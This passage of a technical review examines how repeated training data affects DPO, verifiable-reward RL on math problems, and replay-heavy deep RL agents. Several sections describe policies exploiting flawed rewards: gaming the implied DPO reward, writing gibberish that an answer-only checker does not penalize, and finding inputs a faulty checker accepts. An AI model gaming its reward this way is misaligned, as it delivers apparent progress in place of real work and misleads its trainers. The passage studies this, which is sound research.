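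Rafailov and colleagues tested whether direct training leads to overoptimization. They trained Pythia language models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. With weak KL penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of the pass, or about 180 of 720 updates at a batch size of 128. Quality then declined while KL divergence kept growing. With 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the pattern across many runs is more reliable evidence than any single peak. Further tests with Gemma 2 2B and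 a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons showed similar trends.

Repeated labels are unlikely to explain this early decline, because each update during a first pass uses comparisons that the policy has not trained on before. It seems more likely that the policy is exploiting the implied reward, which becomes unreliable on the summaries the policy starts to write.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results when the win rate replaced the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the divergence fit about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and fall in the win rate but don't determine its exact shape.

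The smallest models began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest ones trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered when the reward model was held fixed. Under DPO, however, a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and they had found larger reward models to be more robust.

The comparison between methods suggests that growing reward gaps are only part of the problem, and that limiting the gap on each label doesn't prevent the decline by itself. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than the other methods at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, as its theory predicts. But SLiC performed much like DPO, even though its loss stops pushing a pair apart once the implied gap reaches one point.

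Held-out labels did little to help detect it. For DPO and SLiC, the implied reward's accuracy on these labels was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO, the relationship was weak and disappeared within each model size. A team that stops DPO training when held-out accuracy levels off may therefore stop far from the best policy.

### Policies that improved over three passes

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) report a seemingly opposite result in *Zephyr*. They trained Mistral 7B, an open language model, to imitate example conversations, then applied DPO to comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4. After one pass, the policy ranked nearly all of its training pairs correctly. The team took this as a sign of strong overfitting, but their best model came from three passes.

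| DPO passes | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Both tests use GPT-4 to judge the quality of chat answers. Each AlpacaEval figure has a reported uncertainty of about one percentage point, so the gain there is probably real. But longer DPO training made the policy worse if the earlier imitation stage had lasted more than one pass.

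Perfect training accuracy means only that the implied reward is higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one in every training comparison. Two more passes over the data could still widen those gaps and change what the policy writes.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, also varied the number of passes. Their method adds a term to the DPO loss that trains the policy to explain why the chosen answer is better, using explanations written by a language model. The table shows how often the resulting policy beat an ordinary DPO policy, according to GPT-4o.

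| Passes | General explanations | Detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% |

The margin of error is just under three points, so extra passes had no clear effect. This is weak evidence about ordinary DPO, because only the policies that learned to write explanations received extra passes, and learning to write them could have made training more stable.

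The same paper contains a more worrying result for DPO, from training that used each comparison only once. With up to 12,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, the ordinary DPO policy did worse against its starting model as the number of labels grew. Just and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to a length bias in the data, where chosen answers averaged 1,305 characters and rejected ones 1,124. On a second dataset, where chosen answers were shorter than rejected ones, more labels helped until the win rate levelled off at about 60%.

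### Why the results can differ

The amount of optimization in a pass varies, so you can't tell when a policy will peak by counting passes. A policy that is still well short of its peak can gain from a second or third pass, while one with a weak KL penalty may peak before finishing its first. Counting updates doesn't locate the peak either. Zephyr's three passes took about 6,000 updates, more than 30 times as many as the Pythia models had made a quarter of the way through their pass. The peak learning rate was the same, but the batch sizes, optimizers and starting models all differed.

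The choice of judge probably explains part of the disagreement. GPT-4 both labeled Zephyr's training data and judged its answers, so a policy that learned GPT-4's biases would have seemed to improve. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor long answers and models trained on its own outputs. GPT-4 also judged the Pythia models, but they learned from human labels, so they got no such advantage. Just and colleagues asked their judge which answer was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", which would penalize the long answers that UltraFeedback encourages. More DPO training on UltraFeedback could therefore appear to help under one judge and hurt under another.

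None of these three studies isolates the effect of repetition in ordinary DPO. A team could do so by comparing three passes over 20,000 labels with one pass over 60,000 from the same source, keeping β, the batch size and the learning rate schedule the same, and plotting quality against KL divergence for both runs. If the curves coincided, repetition would matter only because it moves the policy further. If the three-pass curve were lower, reusing the labels would also be reducing quality in some other way.

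Until a team has such evidence for its own setup, it is safer to save several checkpoints within each pass and compare their answers. If a language model judges those answers, it should be a different model from the one that labeled the training data.

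## Repeating data when the answers can be checked exactly

When extra training on human comparisons does harm, it is hard to tell whether the cause is repeated data or a wrong reward. Math problems make these causes easier to separate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each output, for example by comparing its final answer with a stored reference answer and returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the check is exact, the policy has no learned reward to exploit, so any harm must come from the repetition or from the length of training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model trained this way, gives a similar reason for choosing RLVR, which is that there is no reward model whose noise could dominate training.

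### New attempts at the same problem

Each time a problem comes up, the current policy writes a new set of attempts and the program scores them. Most of the experiments below used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the policy. A problem that the policy has mastered therefore mostly stops affecting training, whereas the logistic loss on a human label keeps widening the gap between two scores.

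*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, explains that when answers can be checked exactly, the main difficulty becomes finding correct answers, which may be rare, rather than estimating a hidden reward from noisy preferences.

### How many repeats before performance falls

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition directly by training Qwen2.5 models on math problems. They kept the total number of training samples fixed and varied how many were distinct:

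distinct problems × reuse factor = total samples

Every run had the same amount of training because the total number of problem uses, counting repeats, was fixed. With a total of 50,000, for instance, a reuse factor of 25 would mean 2,000 distinct problems, and a factor of 100 would mean 500. Performance on held-out problems did not decline significantly at reuse factors up to 25, but there were clear signs of overfitting at 100.

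A small decline could have gone unnoticed, because repeated runs of the same Qwen2.5 model in the team's main experiments had a standard deviation of up to 1.5 percentage points. The order of the problems also differed between runs, since each pass went from easy problems to hard ones. A run with 25 passes returned to easy problems 24 times, while a run with one pass never did. Still, the result is good evidence that a policy can tolerate far more passes over checked problems than the one to three that most teams use for reward models.

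By other measures, the harm from repeating data appears much sooner. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over a standard set of math problems. During the first five passes, accuracy rose on both the training and validation problems. After that, training accuracy climbed from 68.7% to 77.1%, while validation accuracy stayed at about 72%.

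The later passes also made the policy less likely to solve a problem when it had many attempts. On two harder benchmarks, accuracy with a single attempt barely changed between passes 5 and 20, going from 37.3% to 37.7%. But the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

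1 − (1 − p)^k

If a policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If training reduces the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 23%, although accuracy with one attempt drops by less than a percentage point. Each update favors solutions that the policy already tends to find, so the policy can lose rare but correct approaches even if every score is right.

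Chen and colleagues supported this explanation by training only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. Failed attempts earned a reward of −1, so the policy could still learn from them. On difficult benchmarks, this raised the success rate over 256 attempts above the starting model's, while training on problems with more successes lowered it. But the team didn't compare 20 passes with an equally long run on new problems, so the narrowing may come from long training rather than repetition.

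*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports an earlier decline. A second and third pass over 363 agent tasks brought no improvement, and performance eventually got worse. The paper describes this as consistent with overfitting, but the reward on the training tasks fell too, whereas overfitting would normally raise it. Unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation. The policy had also trained on 3,000 example solutions to the same tasks before reinforcement learning, so the first pass was not its first exposure to them.

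### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on a single algebra problem about the wind pressure on a sail. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight attempts per copy, which gave 1,024 attempts at each step.

Training on a single problem raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, raised it to 73.6%. The policy trained on one problem was solving it almost every time before step 100, but its average score on six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the problem. The policy's solutions to the training problem then became multilingual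 gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate. The program checked only the final answer, so the reward didn't penalize the gibberish.

Most of the gain came from learning to present answers in the format that the test required, not from better mathematics. The starting model often didn't use that format. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it only for doing so, whether or not the answer was correct, accuracy rose to 65.4%. That rise was about four fifths of the improvement from rewarding correct answers. Format also accounted for much of the gain from the larger dataset, so the comparison between one problem and 1,209 is partly between two ways to teach the same format.

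The result also depends on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's performance began to decline within 200 steps in almost every setup. A model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model got worse after about 100 steps of training on a single problem, but kept improving for longer with four or 16 problems.

In a follow-up paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a single problem that combined biology, chemistry and physics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it for 140 steps, or about 287,000 attempts. Its average score across subjects was 30.8, compared with 25.0 after training on 1,389 selected math problems and 19.5 after training on the full set they came from. On math alone, the three scores were almost equal, at 38.3, 38.0 and 37.2.

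Here too, much of the ability was probably present before training. The untrained model averaged 6.4, but adding one algebra example to its prompt raised its average to 19.4. These experiments show that a policy can train on one problem for a very long time without much harm, but they are weaker evidence that training on one problem improves it as much as training on a thousand.

### When the check is wrong

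A program can also check answers against an inaccurate reference answer. The reference answer to the sail problem was 12.8, although the correct value is closer to 12.7. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with other reference answers.

| Reference answer | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| 12.8 (slightly wrong) | 74.8% |
| 4 (wrong, but the policy sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
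| A large number the policy never gives | 64.4% |

The wrong answer did more damage when the policy could produce it and receive the reward. When the policy never produced it, training resembled a run with no reward, in which a term that encourages varied outputs was enough to reach 63.4%.

Repetition makes such mistakes easier to find. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts an output that the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts. The policy has less than a 0.1% chance of finding this flaw in eight attempts, but would find it about 140 times in 1.4 million attempts, even if the policy never changed. In practice, each discovery makes the next one more likely. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that a verifier may be noisy or biased, for instance when a language model acts as the judge. With such a judge, the policy again has a learned reward to exploit.

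### Repeating the same text

In supervised fine-tuning, every pass repeats the same target text, so the model sees no new attempts. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* still found that repetition helped when Olmo3-7B, an open language model, was trained on long worked solutions with the number of updates fixed at 51,200. The table shows the results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

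| Passes | Distinct examples | Answers finished | Correct among finished | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 46% | 28% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 41% | 40% |

Overall accuracy tripled because the model learned to finish its answers within the length limit. Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. The model's reasoning may still have improved somewhat, since the questions it finished after one pass were probably easier than average.

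Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 passes over 400 examples, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% for the model trained on correct ones. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, but the result also suggests that repetition mainly taught the model how to set out a long solution.

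The benefit of repeating data levelled off when the model could predict nearly every word of its training text, and smaller models could get worse after that. Across three benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy peaked at 29.1% after eight passes over the data and fell to 12.4% after 128.

### What another pass is worth

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, define an effective reuse rate that converts passes into new data. Suppose a model trains for K passes over N examples, and let N′ be the smallest number of examples that would give an equally low test loss in a single pass. With the best learning rate for each case, the rate is

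E(K, N) = N′ / N

A rate of 3 means that the repeated passes were worth as much as one pass over a dataset three times as large. For one class of linear regression problems with noisy data, the team proved that for large N

E ≈ K, when K is much smaller than log N

E ≈ c · log N, when K is much larger than log N

Early passes are therefore worth almost as much as new data, while later ones add almost nothing. The constant c is the average squared size of the input features divided by four times the smallest. If the average is four times the smallest, c is 1. The ceiling is then about 9.2 for 10,000 examples, so many passes over them would be worth one pass over about 92,000 examples. For a million examples, the ceiling is 13.8. These figures only illustrate the trend, because the theorem describes the limit of very large datasets. The ceiling grows logarithmically with dataset size when the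 learning rate is constant. With a decaying rate, it stays below a fixed value that depends on the data.

Yan and colleagues also found in language model pretraining that larger datasets tolerated more passes. An earlier formula by Muennighoff and colleagues had ignored dataset size:

E = 1 + 15.39 · (1 − e^(−(K − 1)/15.39))

It gives 3.7 for four passes and 10.6 for 16, with a ceiling of 16.4.

We can roughly apply the same measure to human-style comparisons. Gao and colleagues measured the loss after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, one pass over 8,000, and four passes over 2,000. If we interpolate between the two single-pass losses, the four passes were worth one pass over about 2,200 to 2,400 comparisons, a rate of 1.1 to 1.2. This is a crude estimate from reward models that had barely begun to learn. For checked math problems, by contrast, the results of Tan and colleagues imply a rate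 of roughly 25 at 25 passes, if we use accuracy in place of loss.

In the fine-tuning experiments, 16 passes over 3,200 examples led to higher benchmark accuracy than one pass over 51,200, so by that measure each repeated example was worth more than 16 examples used once. But validation loss rose with repetition, so the same training would look much less useful if we measured loss.

The spacing between repeats may also matter. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on 0.8 billion tokens of math text mixed with varying amounts of web text. Math performance peaked after about 30 passes when each pass contained 0.85 billion tokens in total, and after about 175 passes when each contained 1.6 billion. The team's explanation is that text becomes useful again once the model has partly forgotten it. The team also considers the variety added by the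 web text important.

### From reference answers to human labels

A single reference answer let a program score 1.4 million attempts at the sail problem, while a human comparison covers only two outputs. Repeating a prompt in RLHF also produces new outputs, but the reward model scores them using what it learned from the same labels, so the scores add no information about what people want. To get new information, a team would have to ask people to judge the new outputs. At $1.30 each, 1.4 million judgments would cost about $1.8 million for one prompt.

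The tolerance for 25 passes is therefore evidence about reusing prompts, but it is little evidence about reusing labels. A team doing RLHF can probably repeat its prompts many times without much harm from the repetition itself, but each pass gives the policy more chances to find the reward model's errors. Collecting more prompts would not correct those errors.

The narrowing that Chen and colleagues measured probably also happens in RLHF, because it doesn't depend on mistakes in the reward. If a policy's answers become more alike during a long RLHF run, that alone is not evidence that the policy is exploiting its reward model. The team would need new human judgments of those answers to find out.

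## Heavy replay and network resets in deep reinforcement learning

A policy can train on the same math problems many times when its answers are checked, partly because it writes new attempts each time. Agents that learn to play games or control robots instead store their experience and train on the same records hundreds or thousands of times, far more often than developers reuse human labels. Their performance often collapses when they reuse the records too heavily. How far this applies to reward models depends on why the collapse happens.

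### Stored experience and the replay ratio

After each action, the agent saves a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. These records make up the replay buffer. The training algorithm repeatedly draws a random batch from the buffer and uses it to update the agent's networks.

One of them is the value network, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per step. Nobody observes this total directly, so the algorithm trains the network toward a target built from one observed reward and the network's own estimate for the next situation:

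target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the observed reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Only r and s′ come from the environment. If γ is 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, the true total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so any higher estimate must be wrong.

The replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per new step of experience, varies between algorithms. The original DQN agent for Atari games used a ratio of 0.25, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control, uses 1 (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

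Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps and trains on batches of 32 records. At a replay ratio of 1, it uses each record 32 times on average, and at a ratio of 8, 256 times. Older records get more use because they have been in the buffer longer. With uniform sampling, the expected number of uses of a record from step i is about

replay ratio × batch size × log(total steps / i)

At a ratio of 8, the agent uses a record from step 1,000 about 1,180 times and one from step 50,000 about 180 times.

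### The primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents overfit their earliest experience and then fail to learn from what comes later. In their most extreme test, a SAC agent had to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 records, the team made 100,000 updates on them, a treatment they called heavy priming. At SAC's typical batch size of 256, this would have used each record about 256,000 times. The team then resumed ordinary training at one update per step, but the agent never recovered, even after almost a million new steps.

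An agent might fail simply because it collects poor data. To test this, the team trained SAC at nine updates per step, which made it perform badly, and then gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized copy. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the stored data was good enough to learn from even though the old network could no longer use it.

That result suggested resets as a remedy. A reset reinitializes some or all of a network's weights but keeps the replay buffer. The team tried periodic resets on three agents.

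| Agent and tasks | What the team reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, 10 control tasks | Whole networks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, 19 control tasks from images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

An Atari score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches human level. The maximum score on the control tasks is 1,000. Each figure averages the middle half of the runs and comes from the best of several training settings.

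Resetting the network makes performance drop sharply, but on an easy running task the agent recovered within a few thousand steps. The recovery depends on keeping the replay buffer. When the team also emptied the buffer, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

The benefit of resets grew with the replay ratio. The next table shows SAC's scores when each target contained a single observed reward.

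| Replay ratio | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At a ratio of 1, resets lowered the score, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. At 256, the agent without resets scored almost nothing, while the one with resets matched ordinary SAC. Even with resets, scores stopped improving beyond a ratio of about 32.

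The number of updates alone can't explain the collapse. SAC's networks were reset every 200,000 steps, so at a replay ratio of 256 they received about 51 million updates between resets. The agent trained without resets at a ratio of 32 scored much lower, even though its networks received at most 32 million updates in the entire run. One likely reason is that they began training on a nearly empty buffer, whereas the networks that were reset started again with at least 200,000 steps of experience.

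### Raising the ratio with more frequent resets

A year later, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, used resets to make agents improve as the replay ratio rose. They argued that each update uses up some of a network's ability to learn and generalize, and that at a high replay ratio this ability runs out before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore reset more often at higher ratios. The software library nnabla-rl includes their SAC-based agent and by default resets it every 2.56 million updates, or every 80,000 environment steps at a replay ratio of 32.

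The Atari agent SR-SPR used full resets on its final layers but moved the weights of its image-processing layers only 20% of the way toward random values, which preserved some of what those layers had learned. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agent could then train at replay ratios of up to 16 without losing performance.

Schwarzer and colleagues built on SR-SPR to create BBF, an agent for the Atari 100k benchmark. The benchmark allows 100,000 steps, or roughly two hours of play, in each of 26 games. BBF scored above human level after about six hours of training on one GPU. It used a much larger network, a replay ratio of 8 and a reset every 40,000 updates, or every 5,000 steps. The resets were also harsher, moving the image-processing layers halfway to random values. The team suggested that larger networks may need this extra regularization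 because they reduce their training loss faster.

BBF scored about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR at every replay ratio tested, so heavier replay helped both agents by about the same amount. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, followed by the higher replay ratio and then the resets. BBF performs best at a replay ratio of 8, but heavy replay requires a lot of computation, so *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), which builds on BBF, uses a ratio of 2.

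### Overfitting or diverging values

Some evidence supports the original explanation that agents overfit early data. The more observed rewards an agent adds up before relying on the network's estimate, the noisier its training targets become. If overfitting is the problem, noisier targets should make it worse and resets more useful. Nikishin and colleagues found that resets made no difference to SPR when it added up three rewards but improved its performance by up to 40% when it added up 20. Weight decay also helped BBF more at higher replay ratios.

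The usual remedies for overfitting did not help SAC. Nikishin and colleagues tried 11 strengths of weight penalty after heavy priming, and none worked. In ordinary training, a weight penalty lowered SAC's score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which randomly switches off units, lowered it to 219.

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the priming experiment and found a different problem. The agent had to spin an object with a simulated finger. The researchers collected 1,000 records and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them before resuming ordinary training. During priming, the value estimates grew far beyond any plausible level, even for situations and actions in the training data. An overfitted network should be accurate on its training data, so overfitting alone can't explain these estimates.

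The likely cause is the network's use of its own estimates as targets. Suppose every reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, so the correct value is 100. Suppose also that the network has never seen the policy's preferred next action and always rates it 10% higher than the current one. Each round of training then replaces the estimate Q with

1 + 0.99 · 1.1 · Q = 1 + 1.089 · Q

Starting from zero, the estimate passes 100 after 27 rounds and reaches about 57,000 after 100 rounds. At a high replay ratio, the network goes through many rounds before the agent tries the overrated action and observes its actual reward.

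Hussing and colleagues tested part of this account by keeping the policy close to the actions in the buffer during priming. The value estimates grew much less but still became too large. They suspected that the Adam optimizer was making the problem worse, because its momentum carries the effect of one large error into later updates.

The same problem occurred in ordinary training, without artificially heavy priming. At a replay ratio of 32, value estimates for a running humanoid diverged at unpredictable times, not just early on, which is hard to explain as overfitting to early experience.

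The team then made a small change to the value network. Before the final layer, they divided the vector of features by its length:

normalized features = features / length of the feature vector

The features then always have a length of 1, so only the final layer can make the estimates large. With this change, the estimates stayed reasonable throughout 100,000 priming updates, and the agent began learning immediately afterwards. Agents in their experiment could recover without it, but only after a long time and with a lot of new data. Nikishin and colleagues had seen no recovery, but they used a different task and only a tenth as many early records.

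On 15 control tasks, normalized agents that never reset did about as well on average at a replay ratio of 8 as ordinary agents with resets did at 32. On the much harder simulated dog tasks, SAC with resets did no better than random actions, while normalized agents learned well even at a ratio of 1. A reset can't help much if the agent never collects useful experience.

Diverging values are also only a partial explanation. The normalized agents did slightly worse at a ratio of 32 than at 8, and resetting only the policy network recovered much of the lost performance. Resetting the value network as well helped a little more. In one hopping task, the problem seemed to be value estimates that were too low. SAC normally trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, and the normalized agent stayed stuck until the team removed one of the networks.

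### Losing the ability to learn

D'Oro and colleagues' explanation concerns plasticity, a network's ability to adapt to new targets. Klein and colleagues define its loss by comparing a network that has already trained on other data with a freshly initialized one:

plasticity loss = error of the old network after training on a new task − error of a fresh network after the same training

By this definition, the agent that could not learn from its own buffer had lost plasticity, since a newly initialized agent learned from the same data. But the definition doesn't identify the cause. A network whose value estimates have diverged also learns slowly, because it must first correct them.

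Researchers have proposed several internal signs of lost plasticity. One is the share of dormant units, whose average activity is very low compared with the rest of their layer. Another is a fall in the network's effective rank, roughly the number of independent features it uses. Klein and colleagues think a high replay ratio probably amplifies plasticity loss but is not its main cause, since the loss also occurs at standard ratios in games such as Phoenix and Space Invaders. They consider changing data and targets a more likely cause.

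In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished dormant units from diverging value estimates. They trained 612 agents on five simulated bodies at replay ratios from 2 to 16, and stopped any run in which the value estimates or the training loss diverged. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, more than three quarters of the units in the value network's last hidden layer were dormant at a ratio of 16. These agents still kept improving, and none of their runs diverged.

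On Walker2d, a walking task, 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seed exploded at a ratio of just 4. Fast growth in the value estimates between steps 5,000 and 15,000 was an early warning. In a random pair of runs, the one with faster growth exploded first about 78% of the time, and about 98% on a four-legged task. The share of dormant units predicted explosions no better than chance. A later fall in effective rank predicted them about as well as value growth did, but the two began at almost the same time, so this doesn't show which one caused the other.

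These experiments used unusually wide value networks without normalization to make failures common. With networks of ordinary width, value estimates on Walker2d stayed bounded even at a ratio of 16, though only over 40,000 steps. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do. Resets also improved the HalfCheetah agents in all six paired runs, so dormancy, or something that accompanies it, may slow learning even when it doesn't stop it.

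*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured plasticity and value estimates in the same agents, using noisy observations and a replay ratio of 4. In agents with periodic resets, the drop in plasticity after each reset became smaller as training went on. This fits the view that early training is the most dangerous period, and the paper suggests that frequent early resets and fewer later ones might work better than a fixed schedule. Values were overestimated less on a humanoid walking task than on the four-legged running task, and the methods also differed less in performance. This is consistent with diverging values causing much of the damage where failures are severe.

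Diverging value estimates are therefore the best-supported explanation for complete collapse in control tasks. The evidence is weaker for Atari, where Schwarzer and colleagues tested many design choices but did not separate the three causes in this way. Other research treats damage to a network's internal features as a separate problem. *R2R2* (2026) argues that researchers have given it relatively little attention because they have mostly worked on stabilizing value estimates.

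### Networks that tolerate more replay

Many early replay experiments used small networks with no normalization. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with an architecture that rescales each input by its running mean and variance, normalizes activations inside the network, and includes a direct linear path from input to output. This design is meant to make the network favor simple functions even when it has many parameters.

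On difficult humanoid and dog control tasks, SAC with this architecture performed better with each increase in replay ratio, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, even without resets. Resets improved performance further, so they were still useful with the new architecture, though less necessary. Each setting used five random seeds, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen on Atari.

*FIRE* (2026), which proposes a new way to reinitialize networks, cites a 2025 paper in saying that SimBa had failed to scale beyond a replay ratio of 1 without resets. This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' own result. Differences in the tasks or training setup might explain the conflict, but it is a reason not to assume that SimBa can generally use a ratio of 16 without resets.

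A larger network can also substitute for heavy replay. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, tested value networks with 0.55 million to 26 million parameters at replay ratios from 1 to 15. The largest network at a ratio of 1 performed significantly better than a small one at 15 and trained in a third of the time. Updates have to run one after another, while a GPU can do much of a larger network's extra work in parallel.

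A larger network makes better use of the same experience, but only if it is stable. Nauman and colleagues' agent, BRO, used normalization, weight decay and full resets. On the dog tasks, its average value estimate was 58, while a version with an ordinary network averaged 120,000 and earned less than a quarter of BRO's final score. Adding BRO's network to standard SAC without its other changes also gave weak results.

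The need for resets also seems to depend on network size. Lee and colleagues found that BRO without resets failed to learn meaningful behavior at any replay ratio they tested. Nauman and colleagues reported that their largest network performed nearly as well without resets as BRO did with them. These results may be compatible if Lee and colleagues used BRO's default network, which has about 5 million parameters.

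In 2026, *R2R2* described ratios of around 20 as a recent trend, supported by normalization, dropout and other methods. Ensembles of value networks such as REDQ had reached that ratio earlier, but Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues say in *CrossQ* that this greatly increased the computation required. The early collapses therefore depended heavily on the network and how it was trained, rather than on a fixed limit to how often an agent can reuse experience.

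### Adjusting the ratio with held-out experience

The best replay ratio may change during training, because the buffer grows and the agent reaches new situations. *Dynamic Update-to-Data Ratio* (Dorka, Welschehold and Burgard, 2023) proposed adjusting the ratio with a version of early stopping. The method applies to agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward. These agents train their policy on imagined experience from that model.

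The method sets aside a small amount of experience for testing and regularly measures the world model's prediction error on it. If the error has fallen since the last check, the world model is probably still underfitting, so the replay ratio goes up. Otherwise it goes down:

new ratio = old ratio × 1.3 if the held-out error fell, and old ratio / 1.3 if it did not

In the experiments, the agent checked every 500 steps and collected 3,000 held-out records for every 100,000 steps.

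Dorka and colleagues applied this method to DreamerV2, an agent that by default made one update every 16 steps on Atari. On the 100,000-step benchmark, it raised the agent's typical score by roughly 300%. Most of that gain probably came from correcting a default update rate that was too low, since the adjusted agent averaged one update every 3.9 steps. With fixed ratios, performance improved as updates increased to one every two steps, then declined at one per step. The automatic method did about as well as the best fixed ratios and didn't require a separate search.

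On control tasks, the method performed better than the default despite making slightly fewer updates on average, which suggests that the timing of the updates mattered. It also helped when the learning rate was about three times too high or too low. This fits the finding from reward models that the right number of passes depends on the learning rate.

The rule requires a held-out error that reliably shows whether the network is improving. A world model's held-out error does this because the environment provides the correct next observation. A value network's targets come partly from its own estimates, so its held-out error could be low simply because those estimates are consistent with one another. Dorka and colleagues left the extension to agents without a world model for future work.

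### What carries over to reward models

A reward model trained on human comparisons has fixed targets. If it scores an output five points too high, the label doesn't change to match, so the error can't compound as it does in a value network. Scores can still grow slowly with repeated passes. In the earlier calculation for a single comparison, the gap between the two outputs' scores reaches only 13.8 after a million units of training. Value divergence, the best-supported cause of complete collapse in control tasks, therefore has no counterpart in ordinary reward model training.

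There are two partial exceptions. Iterative Data Smoothing builds its soft labels from the reward model's own predictions, but those are probabilities between 0 and 1, so the targets can't grow without limit. Some RLHF algorithms train a value network alongside the policy. Its estimates could diverge, but that would be a failure of policy training, not of the reward model.

Overfitting to noise is also a problem for reward models, and fixed human labels make it harder to correct. If a value network overrates a risky jump, the policy will try it, the robot will fall, and the replay buffer will record the failure. If a reward model overrates a language model's answer, scoring that answer adds no new human label to correct the error.

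The data also differ in quality, since most of these simulations record the exact reward the environment gave, whereas human labels are noisy. The benefit an agent gets from reusing an exact reward thousands of times is therefore poor evidence that a reward model can safely reuse a noisy label even a few times.

With batches of 256, SAC uses each record about 256 times on average at a replay ratio of 1, and about 8,200 times at a ratio of 32. Cohere's reward models collapsed on their second pass through the data. An ordinary SAC agent tolerates far more reuse than that, so the number of uses alone can't explain the collapse.

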